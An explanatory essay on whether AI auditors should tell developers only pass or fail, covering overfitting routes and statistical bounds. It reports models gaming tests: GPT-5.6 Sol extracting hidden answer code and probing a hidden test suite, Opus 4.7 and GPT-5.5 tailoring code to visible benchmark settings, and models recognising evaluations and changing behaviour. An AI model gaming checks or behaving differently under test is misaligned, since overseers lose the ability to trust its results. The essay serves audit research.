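# Single-bit reporting in AI audits: telling developers only whether a model passed

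## What is single-bit reporting, and what do auditors tell developers now?

In single-bit reporting, an AI auditor tells the developer only whether the model passed or failed, without giving a score or listing the questions it got wrong. The idea comes from a worry that developers might use more detailed results to patch the model just enough to pass the same test next time, rather than repair the underlying fault. Withholding the details makes such patching harder, but it also makes the fault harder to repair.

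### Audits and auditors

A third-party auditor is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's safety claims. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research, another private organisation, looks mainly for deception. Some governments have their own testers. The UK has the AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

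In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "audit" for rigorous checks based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and they wrote that auditing in this sense did not yet exist as a field at the end of 2025. The looser sense is more useful here because auditors have to decide what to tell the developer whether or not they had deep access.

In an audit, the developer and the auditor give each other information. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to the model and its raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), a guide to setting up the software around the model, and answers to a questionnaire. METR ran its tasks and wrote up the results. Single-bit reporting is a proposal about what the auditor tells the developer.

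Single-bit reporting suits some audits better than others. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes assessors who generate facts, for instance by running tests, from assessors who analyse evidence that mostly comes from the company. A test has secret questions to protect, unlike a review of a company's written safety argument. It consists of test items, each of which is a prompt, task or scenario together with the rule for judging the response. Items the developer is not supposed to see form a hidden test set. The audit criteria set out what the audit measures and the threshold, which is the mark a model must reach to pass.

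A developer overfits to an audit when the audit result improves without an equal improvement in the property the auditor wants to measure. Suppose a model answers 60 dangerous requests that it should have refused, and the developer trains it to refuse those 60. The model now gets full marks on those items, but it may still answer the same requests when they are worded differently. Developers can also overfit to an audit unintentionally.

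### How much a report can carry

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 test items against a model, 100 in each of ten categories of dangerous request, and marks each response right or wrong. The model needs 950 right to pass. It scores 98 in each of nine categories and 58 in the tenth, chemistry, for a total of 940, so it fails.

The auditor must decide what to send the developer, and can compare the options by how many bits of information each carries. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A report that could take any of N equally likely forms carries log₂ N bits. An overall score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 10 bits.

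| What the auditor sends | What this developer would learn | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Every prompt, response and mark | About 24 million bits (3,000 characters per item, 8 bits per character) |
| Item results | The numbers of the 60 failed items | 1,000 bits |
| Category scores | 98 in nine categories, 58 in chemistry | About 67 bits |
| Overall score | 940 out of 1,000 | About 10 bits |
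| Grade on a five-step scale | B | About 2.3 bits |
| Pass or fail | Fail | 1 bit |

These figures are upper limits. A developer that was already 95% sure of passing learns, on average, less than 0.3 bits from the verdict, because it usually gets the result it expected.

The bit count also doesn't measure diagnostic value, which is how much a report helps the developer find the cause of a failure. A list of 60 item numbers can hold 1,000 bits, but it means very little to a developer that has never seen the items. The category scores hold far fewer bits, yet they show that the problem is in chemistry. Diagnostic value therefore doesn't follow the order of the table exactly, though it is very low at the bottom. A developer that hears only "fail" cannot tell a score of 940 from one of 300, or a gap in one subject from a model that is unsafe in all of them.

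The top row also differs from the rest because transcripts contain the test items themselves, so the auditor no longer has a hidden test set and must write a new one. The one-bit limit applies to each report separately. A developer that returns ten times with ten altered models can collect ten bits, about as much as one overall score provides.

### Where the proposal comes from

Part of the idea was in print by 13 November 2023, when Apollo Research published *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an essay on how audits might reduce catastrophic risk. Apollo Research expected developers to train their models, directly or indirectly, to pass auditors' tests. As a partial remedy, it suggested withholding information about some audits from the companies. It also suggested keeping test sets that developers do not know about, and using them rarely.

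The advice is to use the hidden test items rarely because, even if nobody trains on them, repeated testing selects for models that happen to pass. Apollo Research feared that the models selected this way could be the ones most competent at deception, but it did not propose a one-bit verdict. Auditors at that date could say that a developer should not deploy a system but could not say how to fix it. Apollo Research listed this as a limitation that it hoped better methods would remove.

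The one-bit version followed seven months later in *Closed-Source Evaluations* (Jono, 2024), a short post of 8 June on the forum LessWrong. Jono argued that interpretability tools, which are used to study what goes on inside a model, stop working under slight optimisation pressure, because a developer that trains a model until the tool detects no deception may only have trained it to be unreadable. Jono therefore wanted trustworthy evaluators to buy up new tools, keep them secret and use them as tripwires on frontier models. The evaluators should "not tell AGI labs what failed, just that it failed". (AGI labs are companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at human level or better.) Ideally the evaluators could also block a release, but a good record of warning about failures before they happened would be a start.

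The post makes two arguments. The first, which Apollo Research had already made, is that single-bit reporting protects the test. The second is that developers should not benefit from failure. Jono thought that companies learn from each failed model and grow more capable, which is a bad way to approach a technology where one failure might be the last, and wanted failure to hurt them instead. Low diagnostic value is a drawback under the first argument, accepted to keep the test working, but it is the purpose under the second. Someone who accepts only the first should therefore welcome any design that gives developers more help without spoiling the test items, but someone who accepts both should not.

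Jono describes the post as quick and dirty and admits to not knowing the state of model evaluations. The post treats how to monitor the evaluators as out of scope. One commenter, Bird Concept, thought "eval test set" was a clearer name than "closed-source evaluation". Jono agreed, which moved the proposal from secret tools towards the more familiar practice of keeping test questions secret. Another commenter, mesaoptimizer, doubted that evaluators had the standing to simply announce that a frontier model had failed, since that would take strongly enforced regulation.

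### Withholding what, and from whom

Proposals of this kind tend to conflate withholding the test items, the criteria and the score. An auditor can withhold the items but publish the criteria, as a school examination board does when it tells candidates the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions. Withholding the criteria is more drastic. In the invented audit, the developer would not know that chemistry was on the list or that the pass mark was 950, so it could not aim at the test, but it also could not tell what standard it had to meet. Withholding the score hides how close the model came to the pass mark. Single-bit reporting withholds the score and normally the items. The criteria can still be fully public, and Jono's secret tools go further than single-bit reporting requires.

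Who receives the results matters just as much, because a reason to withhold details from one reader may not apply to another. An auditor might send one bit to the developer, full transcripts to a regulator and a summary to the public. Overfitting is a reason to withhold details from the developer, and from the public insofar as the developer reads what is published, but not from a regulator that can keep them confidential.

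Existing disclosure rules mostly address other dangers. The *Issue Brief* on tests for biological risk from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is meant to prevent misuse by outsiders. It makes high-level findings and study limitations public, shares in-depth methods with trusted networks, and reserves private datasets and specific model vulnerabilities for private disclosure. Buck sorts assessments by whether their conclusions rest on facts hidden from readers, which may be the company's secrets or the assessor's. The dangerous-capability tests run by METR and the UK institute rely on the assessor's secrets. Auditors therefore already withhold a good deal from the public, but these examples don't show whether they withhold it from developers.

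### What auditors send developers now

They send a lot. The published write-ups give a lower bound on what the developer learned, and even these are far from one bit.

METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what single-bit reporting would leave out. METR did not believe the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. A single-bit report would have given OpenAI only that yes-or-no answer, and OpenAI would have had to find the rest itself. METR also estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it accepted them as valid. METR considered none of the three robust. It also reported detecting more cheating than in any public model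 it had evaluated on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer, and in another it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite.

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is much longer. It gives time horizons of 2 hours 42 minutes for a 50% chance of success and about 30 minutes for an 80% chance, names the task suites, and explains how METR treated cheating. METR also reviewed failed runs by hand and found that some of the tasks were flawed. Leaving out seven problem tasks raised the 50% estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. This did not change METR's conclusion, but in an audit with a sharp threshold, seven flawed tasks could decide the result, and nobody who saw only the verdict would know.

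Auditors also give reasons for negative verdicts. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research and development part of an Anthropic risk report, and in May published its view that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, along with its objections. This is about as close to a "fail" as the public record gets. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent the second version on 3 March, and METR published both reviews, with an appendix on how the versions differed.

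Developers usually receive an auditor's findings before the public does. Lucas Sato of METR mentioned an interim report on GPT-5 that went to OpenAI on 1 August 2025, six days before METR's public report. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR prepared a private report for each company before writing the public one. The exceptions are evaluations METR runs without company involvement, such as the tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The developers of those models presumably learned the same things as the public.

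Apollo Research follows the same pattern, despite what it wrote in 2023 about withholding. Its *Scheming research* page lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated July 2026, for which it publishes key findings. The assessment covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with checkpoints saved before its release. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives more detail on an earlier test, in which Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might lead to restrictions. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that this was an alignment test. That awareness makes a pass hard to interpret, and OpenAI would not have learned of it if Apollo Research had reported only the pass.

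The evidence for the two government institutes is more indirect. Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes' pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then fixed, which would be hard to do if developers were told only that the model had failed. In the best-documented case, OpenAI says the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got round the safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests in the test. OpenAI knew how the attack preserved its pattern from one turn to the next, and it knew the test items because it had supplied the requests. CAISI has the thinnest public record of the four bodies on this point, and what it writes to developers after such a test remains largely unknown.

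### What the guidance recommends

OpenAI's playbook, dated 29 May 2026, asks auditors for more detail than many of them now give. A report should state what claim the test supports, which system the auditor tested, how much time and computing power the model had, how the auditor drew out its abilities, and how the auditor checked for distorted results. These details matter because a score by itself can mislead. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 once METR removed the successes that came from exploiting the tests. A pass-or-fail verdict based on the first figure would include the error but not reveal it. OpenAI is the audited party and has its own uses for detailed results, but the measurement problem is real regardless. OpenAI does favor keeping test items secret, and advises auditors to prefer private or newly written tasks where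 they can.

Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies to commit not to view, retain or train on test inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent, and they want secure test environments that the developer cannot monitor. They suggest planting marker data in test sets so that auditors can later detect whether a model has trained on them. These measures would hide the test items from the developer, but not the results. The audit report should give the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and recommendations for repair, and companies should have a chance to correct factual errors in a draft. The full text goes to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary. Single-bit reporting would reverse this order, giving the developer the least information. Brundage and colleagues also see penetration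 testing, in which hired experts attack a company's computer systems, as a model for AI audits, partly because the two sides fix problems together over time rather than treating the exercise as a single pass or fail.

No auditor of frontier models is publicly known to tell developers only whether a model passed. Most of these tests run under confidential contracts, so there may be unpublished exceptions, but METR, Apollo Research and the British institute all do something else, and neither set of guidance recommends single-bit reporting. Evidence on how well it works therefore has to come from statistics, machine-learning competitions and inspections in other industries.

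The balance of power between auditors and developers may explain some of this. The dispute in AI auditing has mostly been over how much the developer will show the auditor. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relations with companies affected the design of its risk report, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. Mesaoptimizer's doubt from 2024 still applies. An auditor that depends on the developer for access is badly placed to announce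 a failure and refuse to explain it.

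## By what routes does a developer come to fit an audit?

A developer can come to fit an audit in four ways. It can see the test items, train for the kind of task the auditor sets, pick whichever version of its model scored best, or end up with a model that recognises tests and behaves differently during them. Withholding the score makes it harder to pick the best version but does little to prevent the other three.

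### Seeing the test items

Outside auditors usually test a company's model through an API (application programming interface), which sends their prompts to the developer's servers, so the developer can in principle record every test item. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that auditors and developers need privacy from each other, and that current arrangements neglect the auditors' privacy. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to keep their prompts. Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether this promise covers outside evaluations, or whether an auditor could check that the developer had honored it.

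Some test makers already plan for leaks. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles for AI systems, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set rather than their fully hidden one. They had not published the semi-private set but were prepared to expose it to companies' servers.

A developer that has the logs hardly needs the auditor's score. In the invented audit of 1,000 dangerous requests, the developer would have all the prompts and responses on its own machines. Its staff could mark the responses themselves and would soon notice that most of the bad ones were about chemistry. They could learn nearly everything from the transcripts, even if the auditor sent only one bit. Marking is harder when the auditor uses an unusual rule for judging responses, but for many safety tests a competent reader can tell whether the model refused or gave dangerous instructions.

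Developers also have legitimate reasons to watch auditors' work. They may want to check that an auditor is staying within the agreed limits or handling sensitive material securely. Anthropic said after an early audit by METR (then called ARC) that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but think deeper access and better information could give auditors most of the benefit of developers' help. Auditors might then waste time rediscovering things the developer already knew, but Bucknall and colleagues think independence is worth it. They add that auditors can hardly insist on privacy because they depend on developers for access.

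Chatbot Arena provides evidence of how valuable these prompts are. On this public website, users type a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers care a great deal about the resulting ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a developer serving its own model through an API can collect every prompt the Arena sends to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers often has to rely on public data or ask the Arena for 20% of the data involving its models. The paper estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained parameters) had together received less than a third.

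They then trained models on a fixed budget with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought only limited benefits on other tasks.

Changing the auditor's report cannot fix this leak, because it happens before there is anything to report. The remedy has to change who can watch the test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary, cryptographic guarantees against logging, or secure hardware, though they knew of no existing work on such guarantees when they wrote.

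### Training for the kind of task

Even a developer that never sees a test question can train for the test if it knows what the auditor measures. If it knows that the auditor will count the share of dangerous requests a filter catches, it can raise that share by making the filter block almost everything, including harmless requests. Bucknall and colleagues use a similar example to argue that auditors sometimes have reason to hide their methods and metrics as well as their questions. They also cite Volkswagen, whose cars used software to detect emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. They suggest that Volkswagen might not have been able to write software that recognised the test so precisely if it had known less about the official procedure.

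The most detailed recent evidence comes from programming rather than safety testing. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. Of the 22 tasks, ten came from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Each had a working but slow program, three visible configurations (settings such as problem size or data type) on which to time it, and one held-out configuration. Nobody asked the models to game the test, and the instructions said the programs should work for any configuration.

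Each run lasted 10 to 15 rounds. In every round the model received the task description, the best program so far and detailed results for the visible configurations, including whether the answers were correct and how close the program came to the hardware's top speed. The model then wrote a new version, which replaced the previous best only if its visible score was higher. After the last round, Gallego timed the final program on the held-out configuration, and the model never received that result.

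Of 65 completed runs, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster on the visible configurations. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration, where the program was less than 5% faster than the original, slower, or wrong. In two of the 16, the model was not at fault, because the original program already ran at the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration. In nine, the model had tuned the program to the visible configurations and neglected the others. Two programs gave wrong answers in code that the visible configurations never ran, and three relied on a strategy that suited only the visible sizes or data.

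One of the nine was a task called sumcheck, a step in some cryptographic proofs that multiplies entries from several tables of numbers and adds up the products. The program Opus 4.7 received could handle any number of tables, d, but all three visible configurations had d = 2. In the fourth round, Opus added a hand-written path for d = 2 that needed only three multiplications for each pair of entries. The program used a general path for all other values. Opus described the new path as being for "the benchmark case". Because every timed run had d = 2, the score jumped and the new version replaced the old one.

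On the visible configurations, the final program ran 8.14 times as fast as the one Opus started from. The held-out configuration had d = 3 and used a different number system, so the program took the general path, where improvements would not have shown up in any timing result Opus received. On that configuration, it ran at 0.90 times the original speed.

The instructions were meant to prevent this by forbidding programmers to fix such values in advance. Opus technically complied, because its program read d at run time and then checked whether it was 2. When Gallego repeated the run, Opus wrote a program without that check but sped up the arithmetic only for the visible number system. The new program was 5.3 times as fast on the visible configurations and again about 10% slower on the held-out one.

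The 30% figure is a rough estimate from one type of chip, with one run for each combination of task and model. An AI system graded the failures. A second AI grader, which did not know the first grades, gave the same grade in 15 of 21 cases, and the two agreed on whether the case was benign in 18. The mechanism is better established than the rate because anyone can read the programs and time them again.

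A pass-or-fail report would have given the models much less to work with, since they were using detailed timings to raise their scores. Gallego did not test such a report, though he proves that even one bit per round allows some inflation of the score. The models' explanations suggest that part of the problem would remain. GPT-5.5 justified one shortcut by writing that "the benchmark sizes are already known", which is information it would have had without receiving any score.

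### Hiding the criteria and hiding the score

Gallego's instructions for three of the cryptographic tasks mistakenly gave away the held-out configuration, which led to a more direct test. The instructions for the task based on Kyber, an encryption standard, listed the two values that an important parameter could take, 3329 and 8380417. The visible configurations used only the first. GPT-5.5 read both values in the instructions and wrote a separate fast routine for each, so its program did well on the held-out value.

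Gallego then reran all three tasks with all three models, once with the original instructions and once with the disclosure removed. With the original instructions, four of the nine programs contained code aimed specifically at the held-out configuration. Without the disclosure, all four shortcuts disappeared, but GPT-5.5 introduced a new one by writing code for a 32-byte setting that it could have known from a public standard. It had also tuned the program for the other sizes, and the gain carried over.

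The number of programs that passed on the held-out configuration barely changed, from seven of nine to eight of nine. In the Kyber task, GPT-5.5 went from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times once it could no longer see the second value. Gallego takes this as a sign that the leak had been hiding a failure. But the other two models failed the task with the disclosure and passed without it, so chance may explain part of the change in any single pair of runs. The experiment supports the conclusion that disclosing the hidden setting causes models to write code for it, but it doesn't show that hiding the setting makes programs better overall.

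The "auditor" gave the models no results from the held-out configuration, not even a pass or fail, but four programs still contained code written for the test because a description of it had leaked. Single-bit reporting withholds the score, but that does not prevent this kind of fitting if the auditor publishes such a description.

The whole standard need not be secret. The models could be told that their programs had to be fast and correct for any valid setting, because that requirement alone gave them nothing specific to target. An auditor testing responses to dangerous requests could likewise announce that the audit covers chemistry and that the pass mark is 950, without revealing that some requests will be in Portuguese or spread over several turns of conversation. The hidden conditions must also be hard to guess. Gallego found that keeping a setting secret did not help when it came from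 a short public list, and he recommends choosing from a range too large for a model to cover case by case. Two of his held-out sizes, 192 and 1536, exposed overfitting because the models had tailored their programs to powers of two.

### Why random tasks help, and how they leak

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the choice of tasks as a game. An evaluator first announces how it will select and score tasks. A developer then chooses a model, and the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score. The developer wants a high score, while the evaluator wants the model to do well on everything that matters to society, including tasks the evaluator doesn't know about.

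Suppose ten skills matter, the evaluator can test six, and the developer has limited training effort. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of the six, the developer does best by spending all its effort on them, because training on the other four would use effort without raising the score. This happens even if no test questions leak. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator knows only some of the relevant tasks, no fixed published list can guarantee the best result for society.

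If the evaluator instead keeps its list secret and draws one task from it at random, the developer has to prepare for every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. A developer that believes any of the ten skills could be tested will train on all ten, including the four the evaluator can't test, so the evaluator benefits when the developer overestimates what it can test. A developer that correctly guesses the six testable skills will still train only on those.

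The loss to society from the developer's choice is at most 4BD. Here B is the largest difference in score between any two models on any one task, and D is the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between how likely the developer thinks each task is and how much each task matters to society. When the developer's expectations match society's priorities exactly, D is zero and so is the loss.

Repeating the test wears this protection away. In the repeated game, the evaluator draws k tasks each round and the developer sees them afterwards, so after t rounds it has seen kt draws and has a better idea of what the evaluator tends to ask. If there are N possible tasks and the developer's initial expectations match society's priorities, the loss after t rounds is at most

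4B × kt / (kt + N).

This is a loose upper limit. The loss cannot exceed B, so the formula guarantees nothing once kt is more than a third of N. With 400 possible tasks, the guarantee lasts 133 rounds if the evaluator uses one task per round, but only four rounds if it uses 32.

However, a score based on one task per round is very noisy, so in a pass-or-fail audit more good models fail and more bad ones pass. With k tasks per round, the variance of the average score is roughly σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the model's scores across tasks. Going from 4 tasks to 16 therefore halves the typical error, but the developer also learns the evaluator's preferences four times as fast.

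Truong and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation based on the answers of 48 AI models to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The simulation had 400 tasks and eight underlying skills, of which the evaluator could test four. When the evaluator never changed its mix of tasks, the loss grew with each round, and it grew faster with more tasks per round. When the evaluator kept finding neglected areas and adding tasks there, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks.

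In this game the developer learns from seeing the tasks. Withholding them would prevent most of that learning even if the evaluator published an exact score, whereas withholding only the score would not prevent it. Random, unpublished tasks therefore guard against narrow training better than single-bit reporting does, provided the developer cannot read them in its own logs. The game also assumes that the developer reasons carefully about what the evaluator might ask, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that real developers' beliefs are hard to measure.

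### Choosing among versions

Developers often finish training with several versions of a model, each a little better at different things, and must choose one to release. If they choose by audit score, they will tend to pick a good version whose score is also partly luck. Single-bit reporting limits this way of fitting the audit, but not the others.

Chatbot Arena is again the clearest case. Singh and colleagues found that it let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the result they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 including the Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

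To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, which had both looked good in internal tests, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

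The 17-point difference between the identical copies was well within the margin of error of about 20 points. But a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models will on average score about 20 points above its true level. Meta's true gain is unknown, because its versions were not identical and Singh and colleagues could not see the versions' private scores. Their simulation doesn't provide a clear estimate either, because they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

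When Cohere went from one version on the Arena to three, the share of test prompts it collected also rose, from 5.9% to 19.4%. Choosing among versions and seeing the test prompts can therefore reinforce each other.

Withholding the score makes this kind of selection harder. Suppose a developer submits three versions to the invented audit and they score 925, 934 and 941, against a pass mark of 950. If the developer receives the scores, it knows that the third version did best on this test and can continue in the same direction. If it receives only verdicts, it learns that all three failed but cannot rank them. It also cannot distinguish a 951 from a 980 above the pass mark, so it has no audit score to maximise.

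A developer can still keep submitting new versions and release the first one that passes. Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish every result permanently and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. An auditor that reports pass or fail needs similar rules, since the public would otherwise see the pass and not the failures before it.

### A model that recognises the test

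The last route is for the model itself to learn to behave well only when a situation looks like a test. Training that rewards good behaviour in test-like situations rewards such a model as much as one that behaves well everywhere. Volkswagen had to write its test-detecting software deliberately, but a language model may learn to detect tests during training without anyone at the developer intending it.

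Models are now fairly good at telling tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use, and asked whether each was a test. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. All three companies have since released stronger models.

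Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. The findings came from a laboratory called Neo Research. The models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

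A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition unprompted, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, with correct and false descriptions moving the results in opposite directions. The gaps between tests and real use were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

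In a smaller experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, in an environment that offered an easy way to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The result covers one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. The line also revealed something about the test's purpose, so the result may not conflict with what Hsu and Arnesen found. In both studies, the model's behaviour seems to depend on what it thinks the tester wants, which gives auditors another reason to be careful about revealing their criteria.

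Anthropic has looked for the same thing in its models' internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), it found signs in 43% of transcripts from automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says very little about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without this information, a reader cannot tell how far to correct the audit results.

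Withholding the score does not stop a model from recognising a test, because the model responds to the prompt before the auditor reports the result. It can also hide the fact that the model recognised the test, as reporting only a pass would have done when Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5.

Sometimes an evaluator cannot honestly report either a pass or a fail. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A strict one-bit report would have forced that evaluator to give a verdict it did not believe it could support. Allowing "inconclusive" as a third answer would raise the maximum information in a report from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits.

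## How much overfitting can pass-or-fail answers still cause?

Each pass-or-fail verdict reveals a little about the particular items in a hidden test set, and a developer that keeps changing its model and resubmitting it can combine this information. The resulting overfitting has a statistical limit. With 1,000 items, ten verdicts can raise a model's score on average at most about 6 points above what it would get on fresh items, and a hundred verdicts at most about 19. Ordinary reuse of tests has usually caused much less overfitting than such limits allow, though a deliberate attack can reach more than half the limit.

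These ceilings on overfitting apply only if the developer learns about the test items from the verdicts alone. They don't apply to a developer that reads the prompts in its own server logs.

### Counting the paths

Suppose the auditor in the invented audit drew the 1,000 items at random from a huge pool of similar ones. A model's true score is the share of the pool it would get right, and its score gap is its score on the 1,000 items minus its true score.

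If the developer finishes its model before the auditor draws the items, any gap between the model's score on those items and its true score is luck. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the score on n items exceeds the true score by more than r is at most e^(−2nr²). With 1,000 items, the chance that the score is more than 5 percentage points too high is at most 0.7%.

Adaptive reuse breaks this argument, because the second model depends on the first verdict, which depended on the items. The solution is to consider every model the developer might have ended up with. The developer starts with one model and would respond differently to a pass than to a fail, so there are two possible second models. Each of those leads to two more, so after k verdicts there are at most 2^k possible paths, each ending in one model. The developer's habits, data and random choices determine the model at the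 end of each path before the auditor draws any items, even if nobody could list all the models.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for each model on that list. The chance that at least one of them is lucky by more than r is therefore at most 2^k × e^(−2nr²). Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives

r = √((k ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n).

With 95% probability, the final model's score gap is at most r. For 1,000 items, r is 4.3 points after one verdict, 7.0 after ten and 19.0 after a hundred. Each verdict doubles the number of possible final models, but large gaps due to luck are so rare that r rises only with the square root of the number of verdicts.

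*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a more general version of this argument. That version covers any earlier results that fit into k bits, not only verdicts, and requires no assumption about how the developer thinks.

### The average gap

A second version of the bound makes it easier to compare reports of different lengths. It uses mutual information, which measures how far the auditor's answers narrow down, on average, which items are in the hidden set. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, showed that this quantity limits the bias that comes from choosing what to report after looking at the data. For a test of n items, each marked between 0 and 1, the average score gap is at most

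√(I / 2n),

where I is the information leaked, in nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats.) Ten verdicts leak at most 6.93 nats, so with 1,000 items the ceiling is √(6.93/2000), or 5.9 points.

| What the developer has received | Most it can carry | Ceiling on the average gap, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 1 bit | 1.9 points |
| Ten verdicts | 10 bits | 5.9 points |
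| A hundred verdicts | 100 bits | 18.6 points |
| Ten overall scores | About 100 bits | 18.6 points |
| One item-by-item report | 1,000 bits | 59 points |

These figures are upper limits rather than forecasts. A developer would reach one only if it learned something new about the items from every bit and used all of that information to raise its score by luck rather than by improving the model. The 59 points in the last row are especially unlikely, because a developer can do little with marks for items it has never seen.

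The formula also counts only what a verdict reveals about the particular set of items the auditor drew, and a verdict reveals most when the model is close to the pass mark. If a model would pass on 95% of the sets the auditor might have drawn, its verdict carries less than 0.3 bits, and the ceiling falls from 1.9 points to 1.0.

*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017), a review of this research, describes the general principle as controlling bias in later analyses by limiting what earlier ones reveal. The auditor could instead use more items, but would need about 35,000 to hold the ceiling at 1 point after ten verdicts.

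### Stopping at the first pass

The figure of 2^k paths applies to a developer that keeps going after a pass. Most would presumably stop at the first pass and release the model. The possible paths are then a pass, a fail followed by a pass, two fails followed by a pass, and so on. Ten attempts allow only 11 paths instead of 1,024, including the one where every attempt fails.

This lowers the ceiling on the average gap from 5.9 points to 3.5 after ten attempts, and from 18.6 to 4.8 after a hundred. A developer that hears "fail" every time could have planned all its attempts in advance, because the answer never varies. It still has several chances to get lucky, but it learns almost nothing that would help it tailor later attempts to the test.

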